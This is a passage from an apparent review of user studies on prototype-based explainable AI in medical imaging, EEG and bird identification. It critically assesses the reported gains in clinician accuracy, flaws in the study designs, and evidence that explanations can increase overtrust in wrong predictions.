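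| Reader | Experience | Alone | With MUP-Net | Extra lesions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | 18 years | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| R1 | 13 years | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0 |
| R7 | 10 years | 73.3% | 80.8% | 9 |
| R3 | 5 years | 75.0% | 80.8% | 7 |
| R4 | 3 years | 79.1% | 82.5% | 4 |
| R6 | 3 years | 70.0% | 75.8% | 7 |
| R2 | 2 years | 70.8% | 77.5% | 8 |
| R8 | 1 year | 63.3% | 75.8% | 15 |
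| R9 | 1 year | 62.5% | 65.8% | 4 |

Yan and colleagues class readers R1, R5 and R7 as senior and R2, R8 and R9 as junior. The junior readers' average rose by 7.5 points, from 65.5% to 73.0%, and the senior readers' by 2.5 points, from 80.8% to 83.3%. The accuracy of the BI-RADS ratings, averaged over three cut-offs for calling a lesion malignant, rose by 5.3 points for juniors and 2.0 for seniors.

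The researchers conclude that the system helps junior radiologists more, which is plausible but rests on only six readers. The seniors' whole gain in the benign-or-malignant choice came from R7, who had scored lower without the system than two readers with five years' experience or less. This suggests that the readers who gain are those who do worse alone, whatever their experience. Of the 20 ways to divide the six readers into two groups of three, three would give the "juniors" a lead at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily explain it.

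On the full test set of 288 lesions, MUP-Net alone detected 75.2% of the cancers and correctly classified 91.8% of the benign lesions, so it would be right about 83.5% of the time on a set with equal numbers of both. With its help, the nine radiologists averaged 78.7%, up from 73.7%, and the juniors were still about ten points below the model. On average, the radiologists would have scored higher by copying its answer every time. This is under-reliance, whereas most tests with lay people found over-reliance.

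In practice the decision is whether to take a biopsy. If every rating of 4a or higher counts as a recommendation for one, the readers would have biopsied 55% of the benign lesions when working alone and 50% with help. For malignant lesions, the share rose from 92% to 94%. These improvements are modest, and the article's text overstates them. It reports that seven of the nine readers avoided unnecessary biopsies and that eight recommended more biopsies of malignant lesions. In the article's results table, the numbers are six and three, and R5 would have sent one fewer cancer to biopsy with help. The text also reports that the senior readers improved by 6.9 points in correctly sparing benign lesions from biopsy at this cut-off, but in the table their biopsy rates do not change on average.

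### Prototypes, a probability and a second look

In the second phase, the readers saw the prototypes with their contribution scores, saw the probability, and looked at each lesion again. The improvement could come from any of these three changes.

The probability is the most obvious candidate. A radiologist who has called a lesion benign and then sees that the model predicts a 90% risk of malignancy has a reason to reconsider, even without looking at the prototypes. MUP-Net is more accurate than most of the readers, so its probability alone should help them.

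The readers' changes suggest that looking at the lesions a second time also affected their judgments. The nine readers changed 310 of their 1,080 judgments on the 120 lesions, either in the BI-RADS rating or in the benign-or-malignant choice. Of these changes, 230 were in the right direction and 80 in the wrong one. In 42 of the 80, a reader became more suspicious of a benign lesion. Based on its results on the full test set, the model would have raised a false alarm on only about five of the 60 benign lesions, yet R2 and R4 each became more suspicious of eight, and R8 of seven. Some readers must therefore have changed their minds without a false alarm from the model, perhaps because the probability was a little higher than they expected or because they noticed something new in the pictures.

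A fair test would have had the readers reconsider their answers with no help, then with the probability alone, and finally with the prototypes as well. Yan and colleagues also tested readers with only the probability. They report that readers made better assessments with the explanations, but the main text doesn't give figures for this test or say who took part and in what order they saw the two displays. If the same readers judged the same lesions with the probability first, part of the gain could again come from seeing the lesions another time.

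In one of the article's examples, the model gave a malignant lesion a risk of 55%, which is unlikely to persuade anyone. A malignant prototype for the greyscale image had the highest contribution score, 33%, and three of the nine readers became more suspicious. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the prototype. They may be right, but readers revised more than a quarter of their judgments across the set, so we would expect three changes out of nine for any lesion.

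The readers also answered questions about each case. Each reader agreed that the prototypes corresponded to the lesion in 77% to 97% of cases. They agreed with the risk prediction in 71% to 98% of cases, except for R5, who agreed in only 10.8%. R5 probably understood the question differently, because R5 and the model were each right about 84% or 85% of the time and so must have given the same answer for at least two-thirds of the lesions.

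Yan and colleagues stress that when the model was wrong, most readers rejected the risk prediction and the contribution scores but still agreed that the prototypes corresponded to the lesion. They take this as a sign that prototypes give radiologists a second check on the prediction. The result can also be interpreted less favourably. If the prototypes seem to fit whether the model is right or wrong, their resemblance to the lesion doesn't warn of an error, and the radiologists must have recognised the errors from their own reading of the ultrasound.

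### EEG patterns: help against no help

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive-care units use it to detect seizures and seizure-like patterns, which are hard to tell apart. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoPMed-EEG, a model that sorts recordings into six classes: seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. Two of its developers, Alina Barnett and Cynthia Rudin, had also worked on ProtoPNet.

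The model's explanations take the form "this EEG looks like that EEG". Each prototype is a whole 50-second recording from a real patient, with no part marked. Each class has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of classes has one more, because many recordings show features of two classes. The similarity score depends on the angle between the feature vectors of the new recording and the prototype. The scores then count towards the classes as in ProtoPNet. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians must still work out which qualities of the signal, such as amplitude or the distance between peaks, made two recordings count as similar.

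The team invited 13 people to the user study, and eight finished it. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them an expert in reading EEGs. After some basic training, each person classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. A random draw decided who got the help first. An earlier version of the article, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), lists everyone's results:

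| User | Correct alone | Correct with help | Stage with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 80% | Second |
| 2 | 40% | 64% | Second |
| 3 | 47% | 65% | Second |
| 4 | 48% | 82% | First |
| 5 | 48% | 75% | Second |
| 6 | 44% | 59% | First |
| 7 | 56% | 67% | First |
| 8 | 52% | 79% | Second |

The users' average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with help, a much larger gain than MUP-Net's. Random guessing among the six classes would be right about 17% of the time. The users also took longer with help, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

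This design controls for the effect of a second look much better than the ultrasound study did. The five people who got help second improved by 27 points, and the three who got it first scored 20 points higher with it than they later did without it. If practice had the same effect in both groups, it accounts for about 3.5 points and the help for about 23.5. The individual results are less certain than the article suggests, because Barnett and colleagues used one-sided tests, and user 7's gain from 56% to 67% would not be significant in a two-sided test. But if the help had no effect, all eight people would do better with it in only one of 256 such studies.

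It is unclear what helped them. The study's screen showed one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six classes. It left out most of the full program's explanation, such as the similarity scores, the weights and a map showing where the recording lies among others. HIVE's screens hid the model's totals, but users in this study could have ignored the prototype and chosen the class with the longest bar.

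No group saw the bar chart without the prototype, so the study doesn't show whether interpretable help is better than the same predictions without an explanation. The article's comparisons with a "black box" concern the models' performance, not their users'. ProtoPMed-EEG separated the classes slightly better than SPaRCNet, the uninterpretable network that supplied its starting weights, averaging 0.91 to SPaRCNet's 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

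Duke University's press release *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, which Medical Xpress (2024) reposted, goes further, reporting that the participants also did better than people who had used a similar black-box algorithm "in a previous study". This comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the people, the recordings and the algorithm's accuracy may all have differed.

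One user commented that it was "useful to have the probabilities", but another wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg", and a third wanted more varied prototypes. If the prototypes often looked unlike the recording, most of the help probably came from the bar chart. All seven people who answered the final survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with help, and three felt this after the stage without help. Nobody had received feedback on their answers, so these impressions are not evidence of learning.

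The users also agreed with one another more often when they had help, on 62% of answers compared with 47%. This fits Barnett and colleagues' hope that the system will make readings less subjective. But people who follow the same advice will agree more often even when the advice is wrong.

The choice of recordings makes overtrust hard to study. Barnett and colleagues used only recordings on which the expert raters had largely agreed, and the model probably classifies these best. The preprint's account of the user study gives neither the model's accuracy on the 100 recordings nor the users' accuracy on the recordings the model misclassified. They write that the explanations help users "gauge the appropriate level of trust", but their experiment didn't test this.

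### Lung nodules: when the model is wrong

A test of overtrust needs a model that makes enough mistakes to give readers chances to be sceptical, but not so many that they reject it outright. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of doctors reading knee X-rays, therefore used a network that was right on 35 of 50 X-rays.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, went further and made half of the predictions wrong. Their model, Proto-Caps, estimates how likely it is that a lung nodule, a small spot on a computed tomography (CT) scan, is malignant. Six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm judged 36 nodules. Four had more than nine years of experience, and the other two had three years or less. They saw the model's output in three versions, with 12 nodules for each:

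- the malignancy prediction alone, on a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant);
- the prediction with scores for visible attributes of the nodule;
- the prediction, the scores and a prototype for each attribute.

The first version shows a prediction with no explanation. The ultrasound study described this comparison only briefly, and the EEG study did not include it.

Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, each prototype in Proto-Caps is a training nodule that illustrates one attribute radiologists had already named as important for judging nodules. These attributes include roundness, margin sharpness, solidity and spiculation (spikes radiating from the nodule). Radiologists had also scored each training nodule on these attributes. A separate part of the network learns each attribute, and the model combines the closest prototype for every attribute to predict malignancy. In the article's example,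 the nodule gets 3 out of 5 for roundness, 4 for margin sharpness, 5 for solidity and 2 for spiculation.

Users of ProtoPNet must guess what two matched patches have in common, whereas users of Proto-Caps see the name of the matched property but no marked region. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a dataset for testing explanations of this kind, describes each Proto-Caps-style prototype as representing a single attribute that is a decisive criterion for the diagnosis. These prototypes are also easier to check, because if one stands for marked spiculation, a researcher can look up whether its nodule has marked spiculation. This isn't possible for a ProtoPNet patch, because nobody decided in advance what it should show. But Proto-Caps requires experts to score thousands of training images.

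When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the scores and prototypes together. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with both than with the prediction alone, while the scores without prototypes made little difference. They were on average "rather confident" in correct predictions with or without explanations, but their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

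This is the most direct evidence of overtrust among clinicians in any of the prototype studies, and the overtrust seems to have come with the pictures rather than the numbers. But Gallée and colleagues show the accuracy and confidence results only as box plots, without values in the text or significance tests, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Another reason for doubt is that each version had its own 12 nodules, six of which the model had misjudged. The article doesn't describe rotating the nodules so that some radiologists saw a given nodule with a prototype and others saw it without one. If the six wrong predictions in the third version were more convincing than those in the first, the radiologists would have made more mistakes in the third even without the prototypes.

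The measure of accuracy was also lenient, because it counted a rating as correct if it was within one step of the reference on the five-point scale. A radiologist who answered 3 every time would be scored as correct on every nodule with a reference of 2, 3 or 4.

The radiologists' opinions were more favourable than their performance on the wrong predictions. The table shows how many of the six answered "rather yes" to each question.

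| Question | Attribute scores | Attribute prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Did they help in determining malignancy? | 5 | 3 |
| Did they make the work easier? | 3 | 4 |

The radiologists valued the explanations as a second opinion and as a reminder of the criteria they had learned. One wrote that the examples can "focus the radiologist's eye once again" on parts of the finding that they missed at first. Some also warned that beginners in particular might rely too heavily on the model. Radiologists could therefore like the explanations and recognize this risk, but still become more confident in wrong answers when they saw more explanations.

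Gallée and colleagues suggest why the questionnaire may have exaggerated the effect. The radiologists normally scroll through three-dimensional scans, adjust the contrast and know the patient's history, but in the study they had only one flat image with fixed contrast. People who are unsure of their own judgment are probably easier to persuade.

In practice the model would be wrong less often than in the study. Proto-Caps was 93% accurate in earlier tests, so radiologists would see about 13 correct predictions for every wrong one. If explanations improve radiologists' accuracy when the model is right and reduce it by a similar amount when the model is wrong, radiologists would make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes would be ones the model also made.

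### Breast tomosynthesis: radiologists grade the prototypes

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to assess the individual prototypes as medical evidence, which the three studies above did not do. Their system works on digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a three-dimensional picture of the breast. One network finds lesions in single slices, and a ProtoPNet then classifies each lesion as benign or cancerous.

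Only 200 scans from 101 patients in the public dataset had both a biopsy result and a marked lesion, so the team had little data. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 70%, compared with 64% for an ordinary network of the same type.

Berti and colleagues had two experienced radiologists score the explanations from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as acceptable. The radiologists scored how clinically relevant the ten prototypes were, how well 22 randomly chosen matches fitted their own idea of similarity, and how much they trusted the classifications of 22 lesions after seeing the five most strongly activated prototypes for each.

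| | Radiologist 1, scores of 3 or more | Radiologist 2, scores of 3 or more | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Relevance of malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity of matches | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in classifications | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

They disagreed with the model most clearly about the malignant prototypes, for which only two of ten scores were acceptable, compared with seven of ten for the benign ones. The model predicts cancer largely because a lesion resembles its malignant prototypes, so a radiologist who finds them irrelevant has little reason to accept that explanation.

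The radiologists also rejected almost half of the matches, giving 24 acceptable scores out of 44. That share is higher than the roughly 40% of ProtoPNet's matches that the Carleton workers found similar, but the radiologists' scores counted as acceptable from 3, the middle of the scale, while the Carleton workers had to say outright that the two patches were similar. The radiologists' average score was 2.85, which is neutral at best.

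One radiologist told the researchers that some aspects of the explanations were "not consistent with the semiotics as we have studied it as radiologists". She meant the visible signs radiologists learn to use in diagnosis. She suggested that the computer might be reading different shades of grey. Hoffmann and colleagues had warned of such a mismatch in bird classification. It is easier to notice in medicine because specialists have an agreed list of signs to compare with the model's.

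Berti and colleagues attribute the poor scores mainly to the small dataset. The higher ratings for MUP-Net's prototypes make this plausible, since that model's development set had 1,152 lesions. However, Yan and colleagues also restricted the prototypes to clear-cut lesions, which may have helped just as much. The two studies asked different questions about different kinds of images, so comparing their ratings can't show whether dataset size was the main cause.

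The low trust scores don't necessarily count against the explanations. A classifier with an accuracy of about 70% would get six or seven of the 22 lesions wrong, and good explanations should lower a radiologist's trust in those. The article reports how many classifications the radiologists trusted, but not whether those were correct. If the seven that the second radiologist trusted were all correct, the explanations would have helped her pick out correct classifications, but if they were right no more often than the rest, her scores would show only what she thought of the display.

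The two radiologists may have been on the research team, since the article credits two authors from hospital radiology departments with "validation". If so, their low scores would be more convincing, because people have more reason to overrate a system they worked on than to underrate it.

### What specialists know that online workers do not

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes another ProtoPNet, this one for breast masses. A radiologist with 16 years of experience reviewed its explanations on 30 test images. According to this work, people without training in the specific task can hardly judge whether such explanations are valid, and may find them confusing or misleading. The tomosynthesis results support this, because an online worker could have said whether two grey patches look alike but could not have told that the malignant prototypes lacked the signs of malignancy.

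Specialists can also question the reference labels, whereas workers in the bird tests had to take the species labels as given. When the tomosynthesis radiologists checked the lesion-detection network, they found that many alarms counted as false were real findings, such as cysts, lymph nodes and lesions that nobody had marked. Counting these as correct raised the share of correct alarms from 32% to 56% for one detector.

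The source of the correct answers matters most when people get help from a model trained on the same kind of labels. In the EEG study, the correct answer was the class that most of the expert raters chose, and the model had learned from the same raters' votes. A user who follows such a model moves closer to the raters' opinion and scores higher, even if that opinion is wrong. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different labels. The ultrasound study avoids this problem because it used biopsies to determine which lesions were malignant.

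Experts also form their own opinions, which can protect them from a wrong prediction or keep them from using a right one. MUP-Net did not change the scores of its two most accurate readers. Six of the other seven remained less accurate than the model alone, and the seventh came close to the model's accuracy. Most readers in the lung study were senior radiologists who judge nodules every day, so its results suggest that clinical training doesn't remove the tendency to accept wrong predictions seen in lay participants.

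The clinicians in the EEG study got fewer than half of the recordings right on their own, so they were closer to beginners than to the radiologists in the ultrasound study. That probably explains much of why they gained 24 points and the radiologists gained five. It also makes the EEG study the better guide for hospitals with no specialist on duty, one of the settings Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

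Lay workers are easier to recruit in large numbers than radiologists. Nguyen and colleagues recruited some 350 lay workers for the bird photos, enough to compare displays that differed only in the boxes. Tests with lay people are therefore better for finding out which part of a display changes people's decisions, while tests with specialists are better for finding out whether the content makes medical sense.

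### What two, six or nine readers can establish

The EEG study had only eight users, but the effect was large and each user served as their own control. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's help improved their answers, but it provides no evidence about the prototypes.

A test of overtrust needs more people because they differ so much in how readily they accept advice. If radiologists varied as much as HIVE's ProtoPNet participants, whose standard deviation was about 36 points, the average of six radiologists would have a standard error of about 15 points, and only a very large difference between two displays would stand out. Gallée and colleagues reduced this problem by having the same people judge every display. But they tested each display on only six wrong predictions, and recruiting more radiologists would not have added to those six nodules.

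The tomosynthesis scores are best understood as two expert reviews. They can reveal faults, such as malignant prototypes that show no recognisable sign of cancer, and a fault that both reviewers see is probably real. But they can't show how common poor matches are. Even if the second radiologist's standards were typical, her 10 acceptable matches out of 22 would be consistent with a true share of acceptable matches between about a quarter and two-thirds.

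Similar caution applies to the individual ultrasound readers' results. R4 and R9 each judged four more lesions correctly with help. Yan and colleagues planned to compare the readers' decisions with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where a reader's answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. A net gain of four can't be significant in this test, because even four changes for the better and none for the worse would give p = 0.125.

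Adding cases or sessions per reader may be easier than recruiting more readers. Ten clinicians finished the first stage of the EEG study, and eight returned two weeks later for another 100 recordings. A third session with only the bar chart would have shown how much of their 24-point gain depended on the prototypes.

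## What bird-app users say about prototypes, heatmaps and concepts

People's opinions of an explanation may differ from how well they judge bird photos with it, as they did for the radiologists who judged lung nodules. Kim and colleagues wrote in the conclusion to HIVE that an ideal evaluation would involve real users, for example bird experts choosing between several kinds of explanation. Three of the HIVE researchers, Sunnie Kim, Ruth Fong and Olga Russakovsky, later worked on two interview studies at Princeton in which people compared such explanations.

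### Twenty users of a bird app

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They held the interviews over Zoom in July and August 2022, each lasting about an hour. They chose participants with varied knowledge of birds and AI. Knowledge of birds ranged from none to that of a working ornithologist, and five participants used, studied or worked with AI every day.

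The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up the explanations themselves. They uploaded three photos to Merlin and used its real answers. Merlin correctly identified an Evening Grosbeak. It mistook a Marsh Wren for a House Wren, a mistake an experienced birder might make, and another bird for a Ruby-throated Hummingbird, a mistake no person would make. The researchers designed four explanations for each answer and asked participants what they liked and disliked about each.

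| Display | What it showed | What participants liked | What participants disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red areas that supposedly counted as evidence | Quick to grasp; could help explain a mistake | Too coarse; no reason why an area mattered |
| Examples | Photos of the predicted species that the model supposedly found most similar | Easy to understand; let users compare for themselves | Added little to the photos already in the app; didn't name any feature |
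| Concepts | Phrases such as "long beak", with numbers for or against the species | Resembled how birders teach each other; gave a final score | Phrases too general; numbers confusing |
| Prototypes | Boxes linking parts of the user's photo to parts of other photos of the species | Visual; pointed to specific parts | Cluttered on a small screen; some parts ambiguous or uninteresting |

Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. Ten found them too coarse, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird". Birders look for a few distinctive marks, and a red patch over the whole bird doesn't single any of them out.

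### Why most of them chose prototypes

Kim and colleagues list 14 of the 20 participants as choosing prototypes as their favourite. The next table breaks the 14 down by background, using the paper's participant lists.

| Background | Participants | Chose prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge of birds | 7 | 4 |
| Medium knowledge of birds | 6 | 5 |
| High knowledge of birds | 7 | 5 |
| Low knowledge of AI | 7 | 6 |
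| Medium knowledge of AI | 8 | 5 |
| High knowledge of AI | 5 | 3 |

The groups are too small to compare, but prototypes were popular in all of them. Participants said prototypes, like concepts, match how birders think about birds and explain them to each other. They tended to prefer prototypes to concepts because the boxes show where the part is. One participant liked that the display "skips over the whole language issue".

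Other participants wanted some words with the prototypes. One had to study a prototype and its photo to work out what they had in common, and another suggested adding a written description. Three participants found some prototypes uninteresting, and one of them pointed out that "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". Judging prototypes by whether they help tell species apart is a stricter standard than the one in the Carleton quality test.

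Kim and colleagues propose a design for Merlin based on these comments. Users would see boxes on their own photo and tap one to see the matching prototype with a short name, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Experts and users would choose the prototypes and leave out those that show feet. But in a working part-prototype network, a prototype that shows feet adds to the score like any other, so hiding it would make the explanation incomplete and removing it would change the model. The name could also mislead users if the network responds to something else in the patch.

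### Deciding whether to trust an identification

Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to believe Merlin. They would trust an answer more if the heatmap covered the right parts of the bird or if the example photos resembled their own. They would trust it less if the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, if the list of concepts included a long beak that the bird didn't have, or if a prototype and its matched region didn't look alike.

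The last of these rules depends on how often a real network produces convincing matches. The Carleton workers rejected about 60% of ProtoPNet's most important matches, so a user who followed the rule with that network would doubt many of its correct answers too.

Before seeing any mock-ups, eight participants asked for something simpler, a display of Merlin's confidence. The display would probably help only if they used it better than participants in Auburn's 2022 experiment did.

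More participants (14) wanted to learn from the explanations so they could identify birds without the app. Four wanted to learn how to take better photos or recordings for it, and three wanted to send its developers more detailed corrections. Someone learning to recognise a species needs a prototype that shows a real distinguishing mark, whereas a developer may learn more from one that shows a green leaf.

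Some participants recognized the risk of overtrust. One said that a convincing explanation for a wrong answer would be "detrimental" to learners, who might remember the wrong bird. Another feared that it would encourage people to "double down on the incorrect identification" and that their mistaken reports could end up in Merlin's training data.

In *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues use the same interviews to describe how people already check Merlin's answers. Participants consider whether the species is common in the area and whether it is hard to tell from others. Some compare their photo with the app's reference photos, and one looks for details such as the shape of the bill. Others ask more experienced birders. Four disregard answers they can't verify.

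Merlin's users therefore already have photos of the predicted species and compare some parts by eye. Prototypes would mainly add the choice of parts and the boxes around them. In Auburn's experiment, such boxes mainly made people stricter about accepting an answer. Most of the Merlin users estimated that the app was right nine or ten times out of ten. If it is that accurate, most of the extra answers that stricter users rejected would be right.

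Three participants who knew little about birds said they couldn't judge whether Merlin was right. Two of them chose prototypes as their favourite display. A box around a wing bar may show them where to look, but they would still need to know whether that wing bar distinguishes the species from similar ones.

### Filters, labels and editable photos

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested whether people want to do more with an explanation than look at it. They recruited 24 people, six for each combination of high or low expertise in machine learning and in birding. All had an academic or research affiliation. Each session lasted 90 to 100 minutes and covered 12 mock-ups made with photos from CUB. The mock-ups showed heatmaps, concepts and prototypes, each in four versions:

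- **Static.** The explanation didn't change.
- **Filtering.** A slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- **Overlays.** Hovering over a heatmap or prototype display brought up the name of the nearest body part. Hovering over a concept marked its place in the photo.
- **Editable photos.** Six menus each changed one part of the bird, for example from a red wing to a blue one. The explanation and the prediction could change in response.

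Participants had about two minutes with each mock-up and then named the bird parts it presented as most and least important. At the end of the session they rated and ranked the four versions.

They preferred overlays to static explanations (p < 0.01) and to editable photos (p = 0.02). They also found it easiest to connect the explanation to the photo with overlays. This fits the Merlin users' request for written descriptions, but the label names only a body part, not which feature of that part influenced the network's decision.

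Editable photos got the worst ratings for having too much information. The six menus allowed 64 combinations, and 11 participants struggled to separate the effects of different changes. In 61 of the 72 trials with editable photos, people changed one part at a time and reset it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend making the display enforce this. Yet 20 of the 24 participants found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used them to clear up confusion about a static explanation.

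Two participants commented specifically on the prototype displays. One, with little expertise in either field, thought there was "too much going on" when the photo changed and prototypes popped up at the same time. Another liked the filter because it gave "a ranking of the similarity scores that I don't need to think about". The ranking saves effort, but it also encourages users to accept the network's measure of similarity, the part of the explanation that people in earlier tests disagreed with most often.

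The evidence that people prefer prototypes to heatmaps comes only from the Merlin interviews, because the questionnaire compared the four versions across all displays and didn't compare heatmaps with prototypes. Ratings of how well participants understood the model didn't differ significantly between the versions. It is unclear what this result covers, because none of the three statements in the appendix is about understanding the model. They are about difficulty in reading the explanation, too much information, and difficulty in connecting the explanation to the photo.

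### What a mock-up can and cannot show

Researchers can use mock-ups to find out whether a screen is cluttered, which words birders use and what people would like to do with an explanation. They can also compare displays without building four models. Panigrahi and colleagues chose mock-ups to control exactly what each participant saw.

But in the mock-ups, a designer rather than a network matched image regions to prototypes, so the similarity could be as clear as the designer wanted. Some real prototypes show background and some real matches look wrong, so participants who liked the mock-ups might like real explanations less.

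The Merlin interviews also suggest that people can accept an explanation too easily. One participant said the heatmap for the Marsh Wren showed why Merlin was wrong, because it didn't highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes the species from the House Wren. The researchers had invented the heatmap, so it could not show the cause of the mistake. They had told participants it was invented, and this one may have been playing along, but users of a real app would have no such warning.

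The same problem affects the editable photos. One participant found that they helped in working out rules for how changes to the photo affect the answer. With a working network, such rules could show whether a prototype stands for colour or shape, which a box can't. In the mock-up, though, the researchers had decided how the answer would change.

Neither study measured whether people catch errors. The comments suggest that Merlin's users already knew which identifications were wrong, and explaining a known mistake is easier than noticing one. Panigrahi and colleagues asked which parts an explanation presented as important, not whether the prediction was right. They acknowledge that interactivity could make misplaced trust worse, since users might keep editing the photo until the explanation fits what they already believe.

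### A test with a working classifier

Kim also worked on *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), which tested interactive explanations on real predictions. The predictions came from CHM-Corr, the patch-matching classifier from Auburn's 2022 experiment. Participants decided whether the classifier's original prediction was right. In the interactive version, they could choose which of the photo's 49 cells it should use, then see its new answer and matches.

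Eighteen people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 72.7% of the time with static explanations and 73.6% with interactive ones, not a significant difference. With both kinds, they accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions. They changed the selection about twice per photo, so the result isn't due to people ignoring the controls.

The next table shows how often they accepted the original answer, depending on what happened after they changed the selection. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

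| Original answer | Answer after the user's changes | Accepted the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong | The same | 47.5% |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 37.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 34.6% |

When the classifier changed its answer, people became more suspicious, but they also rejected more correct predictions. Even when their changes had led the classifier to the right species, they accepted the original wrong answer about a third of the time, presumably because they weren't told which of the two was right. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the controls helped little on CUB because the birds are usually centred and clearly visible. The controls might help more with cluttered scenes.

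### Preference beside performance

The Merlin users preferred prototypes to heatmaps, which agrees with only one of HIVE's two main tests. In HIVE, ProtoPNet did better than Grad-CAM when people judged single predictions but worse when they chose between four species. HIVE's participants also rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores, a check that the interviews didn't include.

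Users' opinions of example photos differ more clearly from the photos' measured effect. Eight Merlin users found the photos uninformative, partly because the app already shows some. But in the measured tests, photos of the predicted species accounted for much of what people gained from a display. So an explanation can seem to add nothing because the app already gives users its most useful part.

An experiment on food found a similar reversal. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. A simulated AI, wrong a quarter of the time, gave its answer with either photos of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People trusted and preferred the lists but noticed the AI's errors better with the photos. Other participants,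 who only had to predict the AI's answer, preferred the photos. The task was far from bird identification, but the experiment shows that researchers can test whether people catch errors even with a simulated system, provided they ask people to make the decision.

The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that people's ratings of how explainable a system is correlate strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their performance, but the final survey found no significant difference between these explanations, empty ones and none at all. So one version in the interactivity study could have helped people more than another, even though people's ratings of how well they understood the model were similar.
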